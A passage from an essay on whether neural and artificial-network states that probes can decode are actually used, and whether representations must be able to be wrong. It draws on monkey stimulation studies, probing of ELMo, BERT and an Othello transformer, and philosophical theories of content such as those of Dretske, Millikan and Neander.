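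One of their arguments uses the theorem that processing cannot add information about a source. Suppose a monkey sees a light on the left or the right, waits in the dark, and then looks towards where the light was. If it is right 90% of the time, its eye movements carry at least 0.53 bits about the light's location. The theorem implies that whatever state linked the light to the eye movement carried at least as much information during the wait. This assumes that the movement depends on something inside the animal, which they note is easy to show by removing its brain.

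The argument establishes more than a decoder can, since the information demonstrably reaches behaviour, but it doesn't show which brain area holds the state. Several areas might carry 0.53 bits during the wait, and only some of them need to lie on the route from light to movement. Finding the right one takes an intervention, and the results can be surprising. Thomson and Piccinini acknowledge that removing the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, doesn't always cause lasting weakness. In some experiments, animals moved normally afterwards but had trouble learning new movements.

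"Observe and manipulate" therefore fairly describes the work in MT, where researchers recorded a signal about direction, changed it, and saw the monkey's report change to match. Observation alone would have supported the same claim about LIP, where the recordings looked even more like a decision in progress. The claim that neuroscientists have observed representations is most persuasive for areas where they have also manipulated them. A sceptic such as Ramsey could still accept every result from MT and deny that "representation" adds anything to the causal explanation.

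### How often the inference holds

Nobody has measured how often the brain uses the information that can be decoded from it, and the experiments above can't be averaged into a rate. Researchers tend to stimulate and silence the areas they already expect to matter, which makes use look more common than it is. Compensation and redundancy make it look less common, because they hide real uses.

The MT stimulation study comes closest to a fair sample of sites, because the team generally stimulated the first acceptable site it came to, whatever direction the neurons there preferred. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites (48%), ranging from 3 of 8 in one monkey to 9 of 16 in another. Some of the other 32 sites probably contributed too, since small effects are easy to miss with a weak current and a limited number of trials. So even in the area with the best evidence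 of use, on a task designed around its neurons, direct tests of single sites showed an effect about half the time. In the fusiform gyrus, they showed an effect at some face-selective sites but not at others.

How often the brain uses decodable information would also depend on how one counts variables. When a monkey watches moving dots, its MT neurons carry information about the dots' speed, depth and position as well as their direction, and about anything else that varies with these. A monkey that gets juice for reporting direction may ignore most of this information. Experimenters can keep inventing variables to decode, but the animal acts on only a few at a time, so for arbitrary variables the inference from decodability to use must usually fail.

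Inferring that the brain uses decodable information is much safer when the task requires the animal to report the decoded variable, individual neurons in the area respond to that variable about as precisely as the animal does, and the experimenter has varied other features independently. MT met those conditions before anyone stimulated it. LIP met several of them and had a stronger link to choices than MT, but the first attempt to silence it in the same kind of task had almost no effect. Most fMRI decoding studies provide weaker evidence than there was for either area, because they rely on voxels that each pool thousands of neurons and often use tasks unrelated to the decoded variable. To better estimate how often the brain uses decodable information, researchers would need to pick sites at random from those where some variable is decodable, stimulate or silence each one, and publish the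 failures along with the successes.

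## Whether neural networks use the information that probes find

Testing sites at random is hard in a monkey's brain but easy in an artificial network, where a researcher can change any activation and rerun the network on the same input. She can therefore check whether the network uses the information a probe recovers. Researchers turned to such tests after several studies had shown that a probe's accuracy can easily be misleading.

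### Probes that learn the task themselves

Early studies of language models reported high probe accuracy for many linguistic properties. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of this accuracy was due to the language model and how much to the probe. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags, from the activations that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those instead. In this control task, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appears. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

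Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the first can also learn random tags well from ELMo's activations. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

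Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from it.

Critics objected to the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task has little in common with language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. By the usual reasoning, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. That reasoning assumes that activations cannot carry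 information about random tags, but activations that identify a word carry all the information needed to look up its tag. A high control score may therefore reflect the layer as well as the probe.

Researchers still use selectivity to evaluate probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the answer to worries about probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. The paper controls for this by randomising labels position by position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis still separated successful states from failed ones at the same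 position.

These controls support only the thin claim, by helping to show that the information is in the layer and that the probe did not supply it. A layer could pass every control and still have no effect on the output, like the severed face neuron.

### Information the task does not need

A network can also carry information that is irrelevant to its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others saw the same number of ordinary pairs, about 70,000. Probes then tried to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the network trained only on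 the past tense and 82.9% on the network trained on ordinary pairs. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular gave similarly close results.

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which are lists of numbers already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a simple network from random word vectors, the accuracy of a probe for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Training only on past-tense sentence pairs does not reward a network for keeping or discarding information about tense, so any that the word vectors contain can pass through. Ravichander and colleagues also found, in a synthetic task, that networks carry information about a property that appears in the training data only as random noise.

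Their networks had no use for the property by design. To find out whether an existing network uses a property, a researcher can remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that this probe's directions disappear, which leaves the probe with nothing to read.
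3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the final stage of the network and measure how well it still predicts words.

Removing any large part of the activations does damage, so as a control the team also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible in this version of the test, so the task was easy.)

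| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

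Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information that the network doesn't use. A probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing the information does not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property hurt performance (a rank correlation of 0.085), though six properties are too few to establish much.

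The other rows need more caution. To erase grammatical dependency, the procedure removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions damaged the network's performance almost as much, so this row provides little evidence about whether BERT uses dependency. The phrase result also depends on whether the words to be predicted are hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, against 0.4 for random directions. They intervened just before the final prediction, so BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as they suggest. And the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later stage that combines activations nonlinearly might still recover the property.

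### An Othello board, from decoding to editing

Removing information from the activations shows that a network needs something in them. Editing the activations can show more, because a researcher can insert a particular false value and predict what the network should do next. The best-known example uses Othello, a game played on an 8 × 8 board. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of her own, and the trapped discs then become hers.

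In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random Othello games, written as lists of squares. They trained it only to predict the next move and gave it neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained a second copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's error rate on unrestricted games was 0.02%.

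This shows what the network can do, but not how it does it. Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. After the seventh layer, a nonlinear probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26.2% when the network was untrained, so the probe could not have worked out the board by itself. Linear probes did much worse and always got at least 20% of squares wrong.

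The evidence so far shows that the network represents the board in the thin sense. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the format of this representation is simple enough for a linear probe to read, although it had appeared not to be. The probes classified each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding an opponent's disc ("yours"). Their accuracy reached 99.6%, against 75.0% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

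The colour probes failed because the researchers looked for black and white discs, as a person would describe the board, while the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours". A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, so a probe for colour has to check whether two things match. A weighted sum does this badly, as it did with the pair of neurons that match on face trials and differ on house trials.

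Suppose a row on an Othello board holds, from left to right, a disc of the player about to move, two of the opponent's discs and an empty square. The player can legally move to the empty square because doing so traps the two discs. If the first disc belonged to the opponent, the move would be illegal unless it trapped discs in another direction. So a researcher who changes the network's activations until the probe classifies the first disc as the opponent's can predict that the network will stop outputting that move.

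Li and colleagues ran 2,000 such tests, each changing the state of one square. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every legal move the network missed and every illegal one it included. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68, which arose because the unedited predictions still fitted the real board, to 0.12. In half of the tests, no legal game can reach the altered board, and there the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it cannot have been looking up a familiar position.

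Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they instead erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the worry that the nonlinear probe in the first study might have computed the board from simpler information in the network. Nanda and colleagues' result also answers this worry, because a linear probe is much less able to do that.

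The edits meet Rosa Cao's condition that changing a state should change behaviour in a way that fits the state's content. They would also satisfy Harding's use criterion, with legal-move prediction as the task.

### How far the board's influence extends

Even for this network, the board representation does not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where a probe could first recover all 64 squares with the layer where the correct legal moves first appeared. From about move 30, the moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a network may predict legal moves using shortcuts, such as checking that an empty square has neighbours of the right kind.

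*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks that predict legal moves also rely on the board when they learn something new. The researchers gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position by different moves, and should often give different answers for different positions. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board.

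The team found a partial explanation when they trained networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to group together boards that allow the same moves, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

This is compatible with the editing experiments, which tested the board's influence on legal moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether it carries over to other tasks. The networks also differed, since the top predictions in the later study were legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% in the original. Together, the two results show that we can't infer that a network has a general-purpose model of the board from the fact that it uses a board to choose moves. Someone with a general-purpose model could count the black discs as easily as list the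 legal moves.

The training data also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises earlier work by Vafa and others on an Othello network trained on championship games rather than random ones. The network accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

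### The claim that language models represent space and time

In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations that Llama 2 models produce for the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and recovered the places' coordinates and the dates. They also found single neurons that track location or time. Most of the evidence for their claim comes from decoding, so it is roughly as well supported as the Othello claim was before anyone had edited the model's representation of the board.

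Decoding coordinates is also a weaker result than decoding a board, because a probe can score well when the activations contain something much cruder than a map. Suppose a model's activations for Lisbon, Porto, Tokyo and Osaka contain only the country. A probe that outputs the average longitude of each country's cities will account for more than 99.9% of the variation in longitude, although the activations contain no information about where in Japan Osaka is. Testing the probe on countries it never saw in training would reveal this, but even passing that test would not show that the model uses the coordinates to answer questions about flight times.

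Editing a network's activations could test whether it uses the information a probe finds. A researcher might shift the activations for "Lisbon" until the probe places it near Osaka, then ask the model for the local time, the nearest ocean and the distance to Madrid. It is harder to decide what should happen here than in Othello, where the rules determine exactly which moves are legal on an altered board. If the model's answers place Lisbon near the Pacific but still identify it as the capital of Portugal, the model might not be using the coordinates, or it might store the capital as a separate fact, as a person could.

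Vafa and colleagues cite the space-and-time paper among studies that look for world models inside networks. They object to such studies because, if several descriptions of the world can be decoded from the same activations, a probe can't show which one the model uses. In support, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows directly from the masses of the planet and star and the distance between them. When they fitted a formula to the transformer's answers, they got a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law each time when applied to a model that received the true masses, positions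 and velocities.

The failure shows that a network can accurately predict where things are without having a reusable form of the quantities that explain their positions. It occurred in a small model of orbits, so it is not direct evidence about place names in Llama 2.

### Features that barely show in the activations

Researchers can miss information that a network uses, as well as find information that it does not use, because methods that search for structure favour whatever varies most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments from 2024 in which networks learned to report two features of their input. The easy feature could be computed as a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a nonlinear combination. The networks learned both perfectly, and the last step for each was a linear readout from the same layer.

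In that layer, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the activations, and the hard one for about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. Most units that carried information about the hard feature still responded more strongly to the easy one.

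Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was misleading in the same way. By this measure, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some comparisons, networks that had learned the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned easy tasks.

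Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons why easy features take up more of a network's activations than hard ones. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the activations. When they trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The second is that there are many ways to compute a hard feature. Two units can tell whether two inputs match by detecting "both on" and "both off", or by detecting "only the first on" and "only the second on". Networks that use different methods, or a mix of them, will have different patterns of activity even though they give the same answers.

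A small invented network shows why the variation in a unit's activity is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. The network has two hidden units, one that is 1 for faces and 0 for houses, and one that is 1 for bright pictures and 0 for dark ones. The output layer uses both units to give the category and brightness. If we multiply the brightness unit's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the outputs stay the same for every picture, but the brightness unit's activity now has ten times the range of the other unit's.

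A researcher could compare this network by RSA with two others, one that has only the brightness unit and one that has only the face unit. Using a bright and a dark picture of each category, she would get these correlations:

| Compared with a network that reports | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Only brightness | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| Only category | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The original and the rescaled network compute exactly the same thing. Yet RSA suggests that the rescaled one is sensitive only to brightness, and the correlation between the two is just 0.50. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, mathematically analyse this kind of dissociation between what a network computes and how its activations are arranged. They use deep linear networks, a simplified type in which each layer only takes weighted sums.

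Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. Every step uses information that no standard probe could recover. The technique is too slow for most practical purposes, and learning tends to produce simpler formats, so real networks are unlikely to work like this, but the example proves that such a system is possible.

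Neuroscientists should worry about this at least as much as machine learning researchers, because they can't check their results against a known computation. If brains have the same bias, decoding and RSA will tend to reveal the easy features. That would help explain why networks with very different architectures match brain recordings about equally well, since they might all share the same few easy features.

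### Whether intervention has become the norm

Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation to the extent that one can reliably decode its content and that intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. They describe this as the pragmatic view of many researchers. It is close to Ritchie and colleagues' definition and, like theirs, leaves open what would count as an error by the network.

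Other recent work on networks follows the same practice without stating a definition. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a language model that activates features for possible rhyme words before it writes the second line of a couplet, and concludes that the model "represents a goal state ahead of time and uses it". The words "and uses it" suggest that representing something does not by itself imply using it, but the evidence the survey emphasizes for Othello comes from edits to the network's activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise describes the Othello network as updating its model of the board and then using it to predict moves, and mentions the edits as well as the probes. Researchers use the term "causal probing" for methods that change a property in the activations to see what effect it has.

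Some recent work still relies on probing alone. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and finding strong similarities between the features that different models learned. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work had provided. The evidence is broader because it covers more models, but better decoding can't replace editing a model's internal representations as evidence that the model uses them.

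Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the Othello network to separate legal from illegal moves, and to tell apart three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. The probes worked well, which is not surprising for legality itself, since the network was trained to predict legal moves. The team also found that the activations change by a different amount after an illegal move, which let them detect violations without labelled examples, though far from perfectly. They report this as a correlation and leave for later work whether pushing the activations towards an illegal move would make the network play one.

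Researchers who claim that a network uses a state are now expected to show this by intervention, but they can still write "encodes" or even "represents" without doing so. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that high selectivity shows a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is a claim only about information. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers that use these words include an intervention.

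### What a successful edit leaves open

Editing activations requires a hypothesis about which ones to change, and that hypothesis can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a network that processes pictures has three units in one layer. The first fires for faces, and later layers use its output. The second also fires for faces, but later layers do not use its output. The third never fires for any picture, though later layers would respond if it did. The network outputs "face" whenever the activations of the first and third units sum to more than 0.5.

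A probe could read the category perfectly from the second unit, yet editing that unit would not change the network's answer. A researcher who saw this might conclude that the network doesn't use information about category. Another researcher might search for any change in the layer that switches the answer from "house" to "face". She could find that turning on the third unit does this and conclude that she had found the network's representation of faces, although that unit carries no information about pictures. Both conclusions would be false, even though both edits worked as intended.

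Existing methods face versions of this problem. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that an edit defined by a probe may not match how the model makes predictions. Their method uses no probe and instead moves the activations in whatever direction makes the desired output more likely and the original one less likely. They report more reliable control than earlier methods on two benchmarks. But in the invented network, their method would change the silent unit as much as the one that responds to faces. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants to steer a model, but one who wants to know what the model normally uses needs evidence that the edited activations also vary with the property when nobody intervenes.

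*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) edits activations with three methods. Two work through the same probes that decode the state, so the paper treats their success or failure as evidence about what the probes found. One makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the target, and the other takes 100 small steps guided by a nonlinear probe. The third method learns the reverse mapping, from a state of the world to a pattern of activations, and overwrites the activations with the pattern for the desired state. Because this method could succeed by pasting in remembered activations, the paper also tries pasting in the average of the ten most similar activation patterns from training. In Othello, this never produces a successful edit.

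A strong edit can also hide other routes to the same answer. Suppose a network adds evidence from the board, worth up to 1 point, to evidence from a shortcut, also worth up to 1 point. An edit that raises the board's contribution to 10 will determine the answer regardless of the shortcut, and a researcher may conclude that only the board matters. Lampinen and colleagues call this problem causal preemption. It may affect edits made late in Othello games. Editing the board there still controls the predictions, with only 0.112 errors on average, even though the unedited network often computes the legal moves before it computes the complete board. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network uses several circuits, one of which uses the board. The edits show that the board can determine the moves late in the game, but not how much it normally contributes.

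The evidence from an edit also depends on which behaviour researchers check. The Othello experiments compared the network's predictions only with the list of legal moves, so they can't distinguish a network that tracks the whole board from one that tracks only the parts that affect which moves are legal. The drawings that Vafa and colleagues collected suggest that some networks track only those parts.

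Finally, researchers usually choose what to edit with tools that favour prominent features, such as regression, clustering and principal component analysis. If a network relies on a feature that accounts for 5% of the variation, they may never think to edit it, even if every edit they do make succeeds. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete account of behaviour and looking for whatever the known representations fail to explain. This would be simple in their experiment, because the network has only two outputs and editing the easy feature would leave one of them unchanged. But a language model can produce any text, so nobody can list all the behaviours that an explanation would have to cover.

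## Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

In the thick sense, a state is a representation only if it can be wrong. For example, a researcher can edit an Othello network's activations to insert a false value, such as an opponent's disc on an empty square, but the value is false only if the activations stand for the board. Scientists in Favela and Machery's survey, however, were reluctant to call a brain area's stray response a mistake.

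A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others, and a state that couldn't be false on a rainy day would not be a belief that today is sunny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that many philosophers therefore regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. An earlier version of the entry describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The philosopher Robert Cummins calls the paper the target of her mental state. The state's content is a cat, and her mistake is the mismatch between the two. An account of error therefore has to supply both a target and a content that can differ from it.

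### Why correlation leaves no room for error

People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose a neuron fires at every face and every socket but never at a house, and an experimenter shows the three equally often. The neuron's response carries 0.25 bits about whether the picture shows a face and 0.92 bits, the maximum possible, about whether it shows "a face or a socket". Showing fewer sockets narrows the gap, but the response can never carry more information about "face" than about "face or socket", because it matches the second category perfectly. So if the neuron represents whatever it correlates with best, its response to a socket is correct.

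In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. On a crude causal theory, a state represents whatever always causes it. Since a fox has now caused Joan's state, the state must mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The cause of any apparent mistake becomes part of the content in the same way, so no state is ever mistaken. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

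The problem also arises without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs. The person has made no mistake, but a theory must still explain why the thought is about dogs and not about questions.

Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the asymmetric dependency theory, is that a state is about the cause its other causes depend on. Sockets trigger the state only because faces do. If faces stopped triggering it, sockets would stop too, but if sockets stopped, faces would still trigger it, so the state is about faces. Suppose, however, that the neuron responds to any two dark spots above a third. Faces and sockets both trigger it through this pattern, and neither depends on the other. By Fodor's test, the neuron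 then seems to represent the pattern, which the socket really has, so its response to the socket is again not an error.

### The reach that goes the wrong way

Prism glasses are a second case of error that correlation can't explain. Suppose an object can be 10 or 20 centimetres to the left or right of a woman's midline, with each position equally likely. Her visual state carries 2 bits about the position with or without the glasses, since each position still produces its own state. But with the glasses on, an object 10 centimetres to the right produces the state that an object 10 centimetres to the left used to produce, so she reaches 20 centimetres too far to the left. An experimenter who refits a decoder while the woman wears the glasses can still read the correct position from her visual state every time, even though the woman misjudges it.

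It is less clear which part of her is in error. Baker and colleagues describe the case both as a misrepresentation by her visual system and as a misuse of a good signal. These descriptions give the same visual state different contents. If the state stands for what produced it before she wore the glasses, it is wrong and her arm responds to it correctly. If it stands for what produces it now, it is right and the error is in how it is used to guide her arm. Choosing between them requires a reason to favour the old conditions over the new ones, and philosophers have mostly looked for that reason in biological function.

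### What the state is for

A damaged heart that cannot pump blood still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan apply this idea to representation. A state can have a function that it fails to perform on a particular occasion, and the failure is an error.

Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His test case was an ocean bacterium containing tiny magnets that pull it towards magnetic north. In its habitat, this is also down, towards the low-oxygen sediment where it thrives. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacterium up to its death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Dretske doubted that this was a case of natural misrepresentation. The magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but they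 are accurate if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection for one function was also selection for the other, because the bacterium had no other way of finding the sediment.

Dretske then suggested that a creature's state is definitely about a thing only if the creature can learn an unlimited number of new ways to detect that thing. This seems to rule out error in perceptual systems an animal is born with, and he later appears to have stopped treating it as a general requirement. But he still held that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

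On his account, the juice gives the trained monkey's face neuron the function of indicating faces. But if the training pictures were all faces and houses, every rewarded picture was both a face and "a face or a socket", so the rewards would have strengthened the connection equally whether the neuron indicated the first or the second. To exclude sockets, the trainer would have had to show some and withhold the juice when the monkey pressed the lever. Learning can therefore determine a representation's content only as far as the training examples distinguish between the possible contents.

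Millikan looks at the systems that respond to a signal as well as the one that produces it. A beaver splashes its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger, so the splash means danger at that time and place. Most splashes could be false alarms and the content would stay the same, provided enough of them had corresponded to danger for diving to help beavers survive. Millikan's theory is less demanding here than Dretske's, which requires a signal's function to be based on reliable indication. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same reasoning to alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the predators each response would help the monkey survive.

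Both accounts make content depend on history. An exact physical copy of a person that formed by accident, a case philosophers call Swampman, would have no history of selection, so its states would have no content and could not be wrong. Millikan and others reply that the intuition that its states would have content is unreliable. Experimenters face a more practical difficulty, because no recording shows what a neuron's ancestors did. In their 2021 preprint, Baker and colleagues describe a forward-looking alternative, in which a system has a goal if it would adjust its behaviour in many circumstances to reach the same outcome, and its parts have the function of contributing to that goal. Experimenters can test this by putting obstacles in an animal's way. The approach also covers neural states too new for natural selection to have favoured, such as those about recent inventions. It still needs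 a measure of how flexible behaviour must be to count as aimed at a goal, and one animal can have conflicting goals.

### What the frog's detector is about

Jerry Lettvin and colleagues recorded from the frog's optic nerve in 1959 and found many fibres that responded selectively to things likely to matter to a frog. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* quote their observation that a frog will "starve to death surrounded by food if it is not moving", but will leap at a dangled piece of meat or any small moving object. Philosophers have argued since about what the frog's internal signal represents.

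On Millikan's theory, it means "frog food here", because snapping fed earlier frogs only when there was food. The philosopher Karen Neander thinks it means something like "small, dark, moving thing here". In her view, a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to by producing it, and a frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value. Manolo Martínez argues for a content closer to "fly", and Nicholas Agar for "small, dark, moving frog food". The choice decides which of the frog's snaps are errors:

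| Content of the signal | Snap at a dark moving pellet | Snap at an edible beetle | Snap at an experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Error | Correct | Error |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Fly | Error | Error | Error |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Error | Correct | Error |

The hand in the last column is a real example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch the experimenter's hand and even their own limbs. Neander cites such cases to show that her theory allows representations to be wrong.

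Neander argues that a theory on which the frog's early visual signal is already about food gives vision researchers the wrong starting point, because they need to explain how an animal gets from visible features to anything less visible. Millikan, on the other side, asks how a tortoise could ever think that there is food nearby if a state can represent only what triggers it, since nobody can see that something is nutritious.

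Paul Pietroski invented an animal called the kimu to test Millikan's theory. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things trigger. They like being in it, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf in the valley, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski thinks it obviously means that there is something red. If somebody plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk towards it. Their state is then wrong on Millikan's theory and right on Neander's, though their behavior is the same whichever theory is true.

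Dennett finds such indeterminacy harmless, and Papineau once thought content was indeterminate in creatures without beliefs and desires. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, however, Artiga counts it against a theory if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. People may disagree about whether a state represents prey or a black dot, but they don't usually think it represents both.

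Experiments can narrow the options. Baker and colleagues describe studies that purport to show that frogs hunt cardboard cutouts as readily as worms, provided the cutouts have a worm's general shape and movement. If so, the frog's decision to strike doesn't depend on taste, smell or texture. Neander and Millikan would both accept this result, because they agree about what triggers the signal. They disagree about whether the trigger or the benefit fixes its content.

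### Tasks, decoders and effects

Neuroscientists rarely trace a state's evolutionary history, and Baker and colleagues describe other ways to count a response as a mistake. One is to assume that the fusiform face area has a task, such as finding other people, which makes its response to an electrical socket that looks like a face an error. If the task is to find anything that looks like a face, as a photographer of such objects might want, the same response is correct. The researcher can defend her choice of task by pointing to what the animal needs, but she is then relying on function.

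Another way to allow for error is to assume a limited decoder. Suppose a neuron fires once for some faces, three times for others and twice for sockets. A decoder that compares the count with a single threshold cannot separate faces from sockets. If it says "face" whenever the neuron fires at all, it will mislabel every socket, although a more flexible decoder could identify the sockets from the count. Baker and colleagues suggest that we can regard such mislabelling as misrepresentation if the brain's own readout has the same limits. But whether the decoder makes errors also depends on the label the researcher chooses. The same decoder would make none if she had asked it to detect "a face or a socket". She also has to know that later cells are this limited, which her decoder can't show.

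A third way starts from behaviour. When a hand closes on empty air, some internal state has probably had an effect that would have suited an object within reach, and researchers can look for the state with this "as if" effect. Unlike the other two, this approach depends on what the state does, so the severed neuron cannot misrepresent anything. It also excludes some causes of bad behaviour. Baker and colleagues contrast a stroke that disrupts a frog's hunting with a worm that the frog hallucinates because an experimenter has stimulated the right neurons. Only the hallucination affects the frog's behaviour through what a neural state stands for. But the effect often fits several contents, since a flick of the tongue would suit a fly, a beetle or any other small edible thing. A state with varied effects leaves fewer candidates. If the frog also swallowed, stopped hunting once it was full, and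 avoided places where its catch had made it ill, "food" would explain its behaviour better than "small, dark, moving thing".

Nicholas Shea's theory combines this attention to effects with the idea of function.

### Defining representation by what can be recovered

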